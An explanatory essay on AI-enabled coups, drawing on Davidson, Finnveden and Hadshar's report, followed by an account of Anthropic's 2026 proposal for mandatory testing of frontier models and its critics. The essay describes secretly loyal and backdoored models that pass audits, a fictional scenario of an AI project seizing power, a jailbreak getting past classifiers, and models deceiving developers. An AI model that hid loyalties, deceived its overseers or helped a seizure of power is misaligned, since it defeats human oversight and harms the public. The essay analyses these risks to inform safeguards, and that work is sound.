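A government that reads everyone's messages still needs police officers to make arrests, and some may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, ask what would happen if AI could replace such people. They wrote the report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They conclude that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power over a country, including an established democracy.

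### Why rulers need willing helpers

A dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers to patrol the streets, collect taxes and keep the power stations running, and they can refuse, work slowly or warn somebody. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders half-heartedly, and enough members of parliament got inside to vote against the decree within three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it partly credited the passive behaviour of the soldiers and police for this.

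People can also undo a successful coup by refusing to cooperate. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where military rulers handed back power because so many people were unhappy with how they governed, and they could not run the country without those people's cooperation. If AI could do the work instead, strikes would lose most of their force. A ruler could then replace even the allies who had helped him. That would make him harder to overthrow, since insiders removed about two-thirds of the authoritarian leaders in Svolik's count.

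An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of human supporters. Davidson and colleagues consider AI that outperforms top human experts at skills such as weapons design, planning, persuasion and cyber attack, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. This goes well beyond expert-level digital labour. They cite several heads of AI companies who expected AI this capable within about ten years, and a 2023 survey of researchers that gave median dates between 2047 and 2116, depending on the definition.

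### The three risk factors

The simplest risk factor is what Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty, in which AI workers openly obey only one leader. A head of state often formally commands the army, so requiring military AI to follow his orders would look normal. Today's military systems follow instructions and leave legal judgement to a human operator. If designers removed the operator but still built the systems to follow instructions, nobody would check whether an order was lawful.

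The same thing could happen in an office if, for example, a president replaced the staff of an electoral commission with AI that took instructions from him. A human official told to discard valid ballots could refuse or call a journalist, but the AI would discard them.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. The head of an AI company is in the best position to create one. He could replace his researchers with AI that openly obeys him, then order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually into AI that an army buys. The army might test a robot soldier thoroughly and find nothing, because the systems that designed it had prepared it for the tests. The robot would behave normally until the company's head ordered it to join a coup.

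There is some evidence that people can build such loyalties. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears, such as a certain date. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that secret loyalties in open-weight models can already get past black-box audits, in which the auditor sees the model's behaviour but not its inner workings. It also describes a leading public model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some political questions, though that is still very far from helping him to seize power.

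*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) distinguishes secret loyalties by how many situations activate them and by how far someone has specified the model's actions in advance. A model that does one fixed thing when it sees one phrase is hard to catch but not very useful. Coup plotters would want a model that uses its own judgement, since they can't plan every step years ahead. If the model also looked for opportunities all the time, auditors would have more chances to notice the loyalty.

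The third risk factor is exclusive access, in which a few people control much better AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues imagine a group of officers with sole access to the most advanced hacking AI. The officers break into the AI adviser that most of the army relies on and make it tell every commander that a coup already has broad military support. The commanders think resistance is pointless and give up, so the coup succeeds without robots having to fight.

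Davidson and colleagues expect access to the leading models to narrow because these models cost more and more to train, because AI that speeds up its own development could put one company far ahead, and because a government might merge AI companies for security reasons. So far, however, OpenAI and Anthropic have comparable models, and open-weight models are only months behind.

Staff at AI companies use new models months before the public does, and safety restrictions like those on Mythos limit the strongest hacking abilities to a small group. Once AI does the research, a chief executive might not need to give most of the company's staff any access.

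### Project Prometheus, step by step

The report's main scenario combines all three risk factors. It is fiction, and nearly every step depends on an assumption about AI progress:

| What happens | What it assumes about AI progress |
|---|---|
| In 2030 the US government merges all leading AI development into Project Prometheus, under Dr Nathan Reeves | Nothing specific, since this is a political decision |
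| Reeves replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him | AI can do all AI research, including improving itself |
| He fears that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons, and his private AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him | AI is a skilled political and technical strategist |
| His AI workers build in the loyalty, and each generation passes it to the next | The loyalty survives every redesign without turning into some other aim |
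| Outside security tests find nothing | The project is so far ahead that nobody else can detect what it hides |
| The armed forces deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that are all secretly loyal to Reeves | AI can run weapons reliably without people |
| The president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, and Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state | Robots can replace enough soldiers to hold a capital |

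The second step is the closest to happening, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, although research involves much more than code. The last two steps are the furthest away. Drones in Ukraine still need thousands of pilots and mechanics, and no army has robots that could hold a city.

The assumptions aren't independent, because AI that could do all AI research would also make the later steps easier. Multiplying a separate probability for each step would therefore underestimate the scenario's likelihood. But the scenario also requires two political mistakes that technology doesn't make inevitable: having a single AI project and having the army buy everything from it.

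Davidson told AXRP that he put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He defended it by supposing that a coup requires two difficult steps, each with a 40% chance of success, but those odds multiply to 16%. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a company and a president could each attempt a coup.

### Three routes to power

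A small group could use AI to carry out a military coup. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few were in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. An automated army would have whatever loyalties its designers gave it. Plotters could control it by setting up a command structure that puts one person in charge, building in secret loyalties, or hacking it. Hacking would be easier if one AI project had designed most of the weapons, because they might share flaws.

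**A private force.** In another of the report's scenarios, a company automates its own research and then most other work, earns trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive has the robots make thousands of tiny drones, which overpower key officials. Before then, everything the company built had a civilian use, so there was no private army for anyone to notice.

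This route requires the most from AI and industry. Even Ukraine's drone makers depend on imported parts, and a company that controlled such a large share of industry would attract attention long before it made a weapon. Davidson accepts that a few automated factories could produce a decisive force only if "more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligent AI are true.

**An elected leader could remove the checks on his power.** This usually happens gradually, as a president fills the courts and legislature with loyalists. Davidson's example is Venezuela, a democracy for decades that most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020. AI could help such a leader plan campaigns, find legal loopholes and enforce neglected laws against his opponents. It could also replace officials who might refuse his orders. If the state earned most of its money by taxing AI companies, he would have less reason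 to care whether citizens prospered, like the leaders of some countries that depend on oil revenue.

On present evidence, a power grab by an elected leader is the most likely of the three routes, and one by a private force is the least likely. An elected leader needs the least help from AI, and elected leaders have removed checks on their power without it. A president can also openly claim that military AI ought to obey him, whereas a company would have to hide an AI's loyalty to it from every future test.

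### Whether armies would hand over command

A coup could succeed with only part of the army automated, because a minority of the troops can be enough. Davidson relies on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, which argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and so join the side they expect to win. That is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that the army supports them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, the army tends to join them. Davidson thinks 10% of an automated force could be enough if the rest did nothing.

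The historical evidence applies only partly to robots, because they don't worry about ending up on the losing side. Whether the other 90% did nothing would depend on their instructions. An army could program its robots to protect parliament against any unit that attacked it, so an attacking 10% would face a much larger force. But someone would have to think of this beforehand, and a president who wanted the robots to obey only him would oppose it.

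Davidson also sees reasons for hope. A real automated army would use hundreds of different AI systems in different kinds of equipment, and one company might find it very hard to keep hidden control over all of them. Armed forces already look for Chinese tampering, and the same checks might expose tampering by a company. But he and his co-authors expect the fear of losing a war to push armies into automating too quickly, and a warning about coups would sound theoretical compared with an enemy's new weapons. No army is likely to give up all human command soon, but a partly automated force that answers to one office is much easier to imagine.

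### Whether anyone would notice

A company that built a hidden loyalty into a model would run a high risk of discovery. Employees talk and change jobs, training leaves records, and someone might keep a copy of the model. A better test developed five years later could then expose a loyalty that nobody had detected at the time. Davidson thinks a plotter might be unsure until quite late whether he could avoid being caught.

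Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, also argued that a company head who can build an AI that deceives everyone else should worry that it is deceiving him too. Even a 5% chance that the AI had its own aims might deter someone who already had a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the AI would have been trained only to pass other people's tests, so the company could still trust a more advanced test that it had kept secret from the AI.

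Davidson concedes that a plotter would have to spread his AI faster than is prudent. That would mainly deter people who take the danger of losing control seriously, and Davidson expects companies to deploy AI widely without much worry about such dangers.

An elected leader's opponents could see what he was doing, but they would still have to stop him. Noticing would help if a court, a legislature or another company still had enough power to act, but it would help much less once the police and army had begun to obey AI that he controlled.

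### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If human refusal protects democracies, developers could train AI to refuse to help with coups too. Davidson suggested on a Future of Life Institute podcast that AI should follow the law and its organisation's rules, and report suspicious activity to several powerful people. Such AI might prevent coups better than people do, because plotters couldn't sway it with bribes or threats to family.

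The difficulty is deciding what is lawful during a crisis. South Korea's constitution does allow a president to declare martial law, and the court took four months to rule that Yoon had violated it. A robot outside parliament would have had minutes. Davidson and colleagues consider three ways to settle such cases, and each could give someone too much power:

- The AI could follow what the authors of its rules intended, but they might have intentions that nobody else knows about.
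- It could obey a committee or a court, but those people could then stage a coup themselves.
- It could interpret the text on its own, but a clever plotter might find a loophole.

In the AXRP interview, Davidson also raised the possibility of having the AI predict what the Supreme Court would decide if its judges were acting in good faith. "Good faith" is vague, but so are many standards that human judges apply. He and his co-authors recommend testing the AI on as many strange cases as possible before anyone relies on it.

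Filan worried that such AI could make the law too rigid. The American colonies broke British law when they declared independence, and an army of perfectly law-abiding robots would have stopped them. Davidson accepted the point. A government that automates its army also determines whom the army will support in a constitutional crisis, even if nobody discusses the question.

Law-abiding AI would also offer less protection against a leader who changes the law first. If a legislature loyal to the leader abolished the electoral commission, the AI would have no unlawful order to refuse. Law-abiding AI is therefore a better defence against a sudden coup than against the gradual removal of checks on power, which is the more likely danger.

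### Fear of a coup as a pretext

Reeves builds his secret loyalties because he is afraid of what the Pentagon will do. A real plotter might be just as sincere. Davidson and colleagues say one possible motive for seizing power is the belief that disaster will follow otherwise. A president could likewise claim that AI executives were plotting against the state and put his own allies in charge of their companies. The Pentagon has already cited the fear that a company might manipulate its own model as a reason to exclude Anthropic.

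The report recommends spreading power rather than giving it to a trusted party. It advises against a single national AI project unless one is necessary to reduce other risks, and recommends that legislators and courts oversee any project that goes ahead. Davidson has since said that a very well-designed national project could be safer than the present situation, in which little constrains companies or presidents, but he still thinks several regulated companies would be safer than one project. He also opposes employees secretly tampering with a model to prevent a coup, because this is so similar to planting a secret loyalty.

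A useful test of any proposed safeguard is whether its proposer would lose power too. Independent auditors who report to all the main parties pass this test, unlike a president's allies on a company's board. Davidson and colleagues argue that even powerful people should support such limits, because none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. This argument is persuasive while several companies and politicians have similar chances, but much less so to someone who already has a clear lead.

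### Safeguards and their costs

**Rules on whom AI may obey.** AI companies can write limits into their contracts with governments and into model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave. Armies can divide command so that no one person controls enough weapons for a coup. For example, a large attack might need approval from several officers, and a judge could veto it. If three officers had to agree and each had an independent 10% chance of joining a plot, the chance of all three joining would be one in a thousand. A president who chose the officers could make that chance much higher.

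The main drawback of divided command is that it is slower, which matters in a battle. Rules inside AI companies can also block useful work, because researchers have to build secretly loyal models to learn how to detect them. Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing such research but logging it for later review, or requiring several people to approve it.

Auditors need more than a model's answers to check it for hidden loyalties. The report recommends giving them access to the model's inner workings, its training data and, ideally, the code and records from its development. Companies will resist this because it creates more opportunities for theft and leaks. Auditors may also have weaker AI than the company they are checking.

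Storing a copy of each model with an independent body would let auditors test it again when they had better methods. They would also need to confirm that it was the same model the company was using, which they can do by comparing digital fingerprints. Nobody yet knows whether it will be easier to hide loyalties or to find them. Davidson considers research on this neglected, because most work on deceptive AI looks for accidental faults rather than ones a person has deliberately hidden.

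If several bodies had equally good AI, none of them could easily outwit the others. The report recommends sharing planning and strategy tools widely, and giving hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems. It says weapons design should stay restricted, with several branches of government supervising it.

Each additional user is another possible source of leaks to criminals or foreign spies, so this safeguard conflicts with measures against cyber and biological attacks. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because giving access to a few dozen vetted people from rival institutions would end one person's monopoly without making the capability public.

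An army could use two suppliers that built their models separately and could check each other's work. Davidson suggests letting one company's AI control a military robot while another's could shut it down. If each AI had an independent 5% chance of containing a secret loyalty, the chance that both did would be 1 in 400, and even then they might be loyal to different people. But the army would have to pay for two systems, and hackers might use the shutdown to disable its weapons. The protection would disappear if both suppliers had used the same AI to write their software.

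Using AI systems from several suppliers does not protect against a president whom all the systems must obey, so limits on who may give the orders would also be needed.

**Checks on AI companies.** Few outsiders can see what an AI company does with models it hasn't released. Davidson and colleagues want companies to tell several outside bodies how capable those models are, who uses them and with how much computing power. They also recommend independent boards and legal protection for whistleblowers.

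Inside the company, different teams should control different stages of training, and several people should review the code. Security measures must apply to the most senior executives too, because they can demand access to versions of a model without safeguards. These measures slow research, and a company may fall behind if its competitors don't adopt them too.

A president could also use government oversight to control the companies. Reporting to legislators from all the main parties, as well as to officials, would make that harder.

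For now, the most effective check on a company may be its own researchers, because its chief executive still needs their cooperation. They can refuse to build a secret loyalty into an AI system, or tell the public about one. Davidson wants employees to decide in advance what would make them speak out. Researchers can also use their influence to get formal checks adopted, but that influence will shrink as AI takes over their work.

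## Mandatory testing of the most capable models: the June 2026 proposal and its critics

An AI company's researchers can warn the public about a dangerous model, but a country may not want to rely on them being brave enough to do so. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed an American law under which outside evaluators would examine the most capable models and the government could block their release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

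Anthropic had previously supported only transparency laws, which make developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so stricter rules might have missed them. Anthropic had this problem with its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei warns that the requirements that hardly matter on a fixed list can take up 95% of the effort. He changed his mind after Mythos Preview convinced him that the risks had arrived.

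### What the proposal requires

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a framework published with Amodei's essay. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a computer performs, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

These developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control (a model acting against its developer's wishes) and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to protect their models from theft, including by their own staff, and regularly test that protection with simulated attacks.

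Suppose a company with $2 billion a year in AI revenue trains a model called Heron. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Heron has 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, so training it takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the rules apply.

The company first tests Heron itself, checking whether it can break into a practice network, guide a novice through dangerous biology, evade monitoring or do AI research alone. When it releases Heron, it publishes a summary of the results. Every six months it publishes a report on the risks of all its models, including any much riskier ones that only its staff can use.

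An independent evaluator then gets the uncensored reports, access to Heron and answers to its questions. Suppose the company rates the biological risk as low because classifiers block dangerous requests, but the evaluator finds a jailbreak that gets past all of them. The evaluator can publish its disagreement, and the company can keep nothing out of the review except confidential details.

A government agency decides what happens next. In the version that limits the agency most, it can act only if a report or evaluation is missing, the evaluator is unsuitable, the evaluator lacked enough time or access, or the evaluator finds that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency's own opinion of the risk is not enough. The evaluator's finding about Heron could meet the last ground. The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on further releases until the company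 fixes the problem or, in an extreme case, restrictions on Heron itself.

The proposal is looser than aviation safety rules, because an airline may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it, whereas Heron could be on sale before the evaluator finishes. An order from the agency after release can still work if Heron runs only on the company's computers, because the company can cut off access. If the company had published Heron's parameters, the order would come too late to stop people who had already downloaded them from running the model.

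If thieves later copied Heron, the company would have 15 days to tell the agency. The other reportable incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely, unless a test was designed to provoke the deception. The July break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified, since it injured nobody and began during an evaluation. A law prompted by such incidents should at least require companies to report them.

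### The narrower bill of October

In October Anthropic privately showed members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent, and large enough to cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The government could not block a model because of automated research, the fourth risk in the framework.

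An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage or deaths on that scale.

The word "imminent" could make the power useless against biological weapons, since an attacker might need months of laboratory work even with a model's help. A judge could reasonably find that Heron made an attack much more likely without making one imminent. The framework's "significant risk" test is better because it would let the government act while there was still time.

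### Why a test cannot settle who is in command

The four risks leave out most military and authoritarian uses of AI. Heron could pass every test and work as its developer intended while reading a whole population's messages for a secret police force, helping an army plan an attack, or helping a president replace officials who refuse unlawful orders.

A test measures how a model responds to particular instructions, but it cannot show who will be giving the instructions next year or whether a court could overrule that person. If one country put Heron under a general who answers to parliament and another put an identical copy under a dictator, the test results would be the same.

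Secret loyalties are a partial exception, because evaluators might find one in the model. But a model that openly obeyed one ruler would have no secret loyalty to find. Amodei deals with state power separately, through his civil liberties proposals. He also worries that neither governments nor companies can be trusted with full control of AI. He cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one check on the company.

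### The rules in December 2026

No rule now in force or adopted combines everything in Anthropic's proposal. The EU's comes closest:

| Rule | What it mainly requires | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Disclosure: a published safety framework, a report on each new model, and serious incidents reported within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Disclosure: similar to California's law, but incidents reported within 72 hours | No |
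| Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026 | Mainly disclosure; Amodei classes it with the other two as transparency legislation | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models, enforceable since August 2026 | Tests: developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Yes, the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model |
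| White House Accord, signed in September 2026 | Voluntary internal controls and outside audits | No |

California's law requires large developers to explain how they test their models and to follow what they wrote, but it sets no standard that a model must pass. The EU's AI Act requires testing for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can do the testing themselves and don't need the Commission's approval before release. The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, a gap much like the one in Anthropic's proposal.

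President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page Accord on 29 September. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a review by independent board members. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027.

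A June executive order also asks companies to submit models for government testing 30 days before release. This too is voluntary, and lobbying reportedly cut the period from 90 days (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

Two House bills would go further. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", even one that only the developer's staff use (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). The bill covers only developers that train models above 10²⁶ FLOP, so Heron alone would not bring its maker under it. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it excludes incidents during structured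 testing, where the Hugging Face break-in began.

Neither bill had passed by early December, and both will lapse if they are still pending on 3 January. One dispute is over whether federal law should override state laws. The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from adding their own requirements on audits, risk disclosure and incident reports. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The industry wants one national standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objects that even a three-year freeze on state rules would be "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

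### Whether the rules would protect large companies

Anthropic helped write rules that would apply to its competitors. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for a regulatory "moat" against competition. Smaller developers complained in August, when the largest ones met officials at the White House to discuss rules that the government kept private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

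Most start-ups fall below Anthropic's thresholds, which addresses part of this objection. For a company above them, two laboratory trials a year at the price of the 2025 biology trial would cost $3.8 million, less than 1% of $500 million in revenue. Delay could do more damage than the expense, because a new company might lose its lead during a wait of a few months.

Large companies could also gain influence over the people who test them. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a rival plan from OpenAI, under which a government centre would test models before release but could not block their release. If the centre missed its deadline, the company could release the model. The centre would also develop its methods with the companies it tests. Khan suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent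 than a new industry of private assessors.

The October bill would let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's framework has the better solution of paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them to developers at random.

### What tests miss

A model's abilities depend on the tools, time and money its user has. Mythos Preview, for example, was still making progress when it reached the token limit in AISI's tests. A model can also improve after its release, when someone writes better software for running it as an agent.

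Rare successes are also easy to miss. If Heron completed a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, an evaluator who tried 50 times would have about a 60% chance of seeing no successes. Criminals making 10,000 attempts would succeed about 100 times.

Khan's more basic objection is that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's contribution to its own development. Without one, the law can't require models to pass a test for either risk. The objection is much weaker for cyber operations, where tests on AISI's simulated networks clearly distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Lawmakers could start with computer security and biology, and require only access and reporting for the other two risks until better tests exist.

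Anthropic proposes repeating the evaluations and giving evaluators deep access. It says it has already begun giving a METR team the same kind of access its employees have. Repeated tests would catch some later improvements in a closed model but would not help with an open-weight model, whose first test has to anticipate everything users might add.

### Open-weight and foreign models

American rules could cover an American company that publishes its model's parameters. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July, Amodei called for mandatory testing of such models rather than a ban (Park (2026), in *Amodei Draws the Post-K3 Policy Line*). But an American agency could not make Moonshot withdraw copies that people had already downloaded. A developer below the revenue and spending thresholds would also be exempt, however capable its model was.

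AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to six months, so blocking Heron might delay access to its abilities by only that long. The delay would be longer if other countries adopted the same rules, as Amodei hopes, or if Chinese developers depended on copying Heron. It would be shorter if a similar model were already public, in which case blocking Heron would mostly keep it from legitimate users.

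### How a government could abuse the power

In June, days after Anthropic published its proposal, an export control order made the company suspend its two strongest models. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day. Chatham House describes the episode as part of a shift towards "ad hoc government control". A president who disliked a company could use a permanent blocking power to punish it, or threaten to use it to make the company drop its limits on surveillance.

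The same episode is also a reason to pass a law, because the government could already halt a model without one. Anthropic's October bill would bar every department except Commerce from suspending a model and would leave the decision to a judge. This would protect the public from arbitrary orders, and also Anthropic from another order like the one in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, which lets the Commerce Secretary act directly.

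Combining agency action with court review would be safer than relying on either alone. The framework suggests that the agency could impose an emergency order that expires unless a court upholds it. If the standard of risk were low enough, this would allow quick action against a dangerous model while limiting how long a president could punish a company without proof.

### Resilience instead of restriction

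Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should concentrate on making society harder to damage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, turning them into products and getting organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, because people need evidence that a system is safe. They therefore expect institutions to have time to adapt.

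They also argue that a model usually can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email could be for an advertisement or a fraud, and the model may have no information that distinguishes the two. Spam filters and banks have better information because they can check where the email came from or where the money is going. The GTG-1002 hackers exploited this weakness by splitting their attack into steps that each looked innocent.

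Narayanan and Kapoor call attempts to limit who can build or obtain powerful AI "nonproliferation". They think these limits will become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, so governments will need increasingly intrusive controls. They also think the limits would leave society dependent on a few companies, so that a flaw in one model could affect every product built on it. Fewer outsiders could study the models and build defences. Davidson and colleagues share part of this concern, since they count exclusive access to the best AI as a risk factor for a coup.

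Resilience means limiting the damage from an attack and recovering quickly, no matter who built the model used in it. It includes patching software, preparing for pandemics, protecting whistleblowers, training officials to understand AI and giving defenders better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer such policies partly because people disagree so much about AI's future. Better patching is useful whether AI develops slowly or quickly, but strict limits on models would do unnecessary harm if the fears behind them proved wrong.

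In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with forecasters who expect much faster progress, they agree that transparency, auditing and incident reporting are beneficial. They also accept that very strong AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They therefore disagree with Anthropic mainly over blocking models, and much less over examining them.

The evidence on cyberattacks mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because patching software promptly and using multifactor authentication would stop many of the AI agents' break-ins, whichever model the attacker used. But their argument about slow adoption applies better to hospitals than to criminals. Criminals and spies didn't have to show anyone that ARTEX was safe, and they were using it by the month after its release.

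The best case for temporarily restricting models is that defences can be very slow to build. If organisations take 358 days to fix half of the known flaws in third-party software, they can fix about 29% during a six-month delay. If they worked twice as fast, they could fix about half. Restriction is therefore more useful when a government also invests in resilience, and of little use if no one spends the delay improving defences.

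Anthropic's framework accepts this, and its second half is about resilience. It proposes that governments fund enough staff to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws, each within a week, and set binding patching schedules for critical infrastructure. It also proposes a reserve of control equipment for power and water companies, along with DNA screening, early detection of outbreaks and stockpiles of respirators. The October bill, as CNA and Baker Botts describe it, contains only duties for developers and limits on the government's power to act against them.

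Restrictions on AI are easier to justify in biology than in computer security. A company can restore its files after a break-in, but a pandemic could kill millions of people before respirators and vaccines reached them. Even a few months' delay would be valuable if governments used the time to stockpile supplies.
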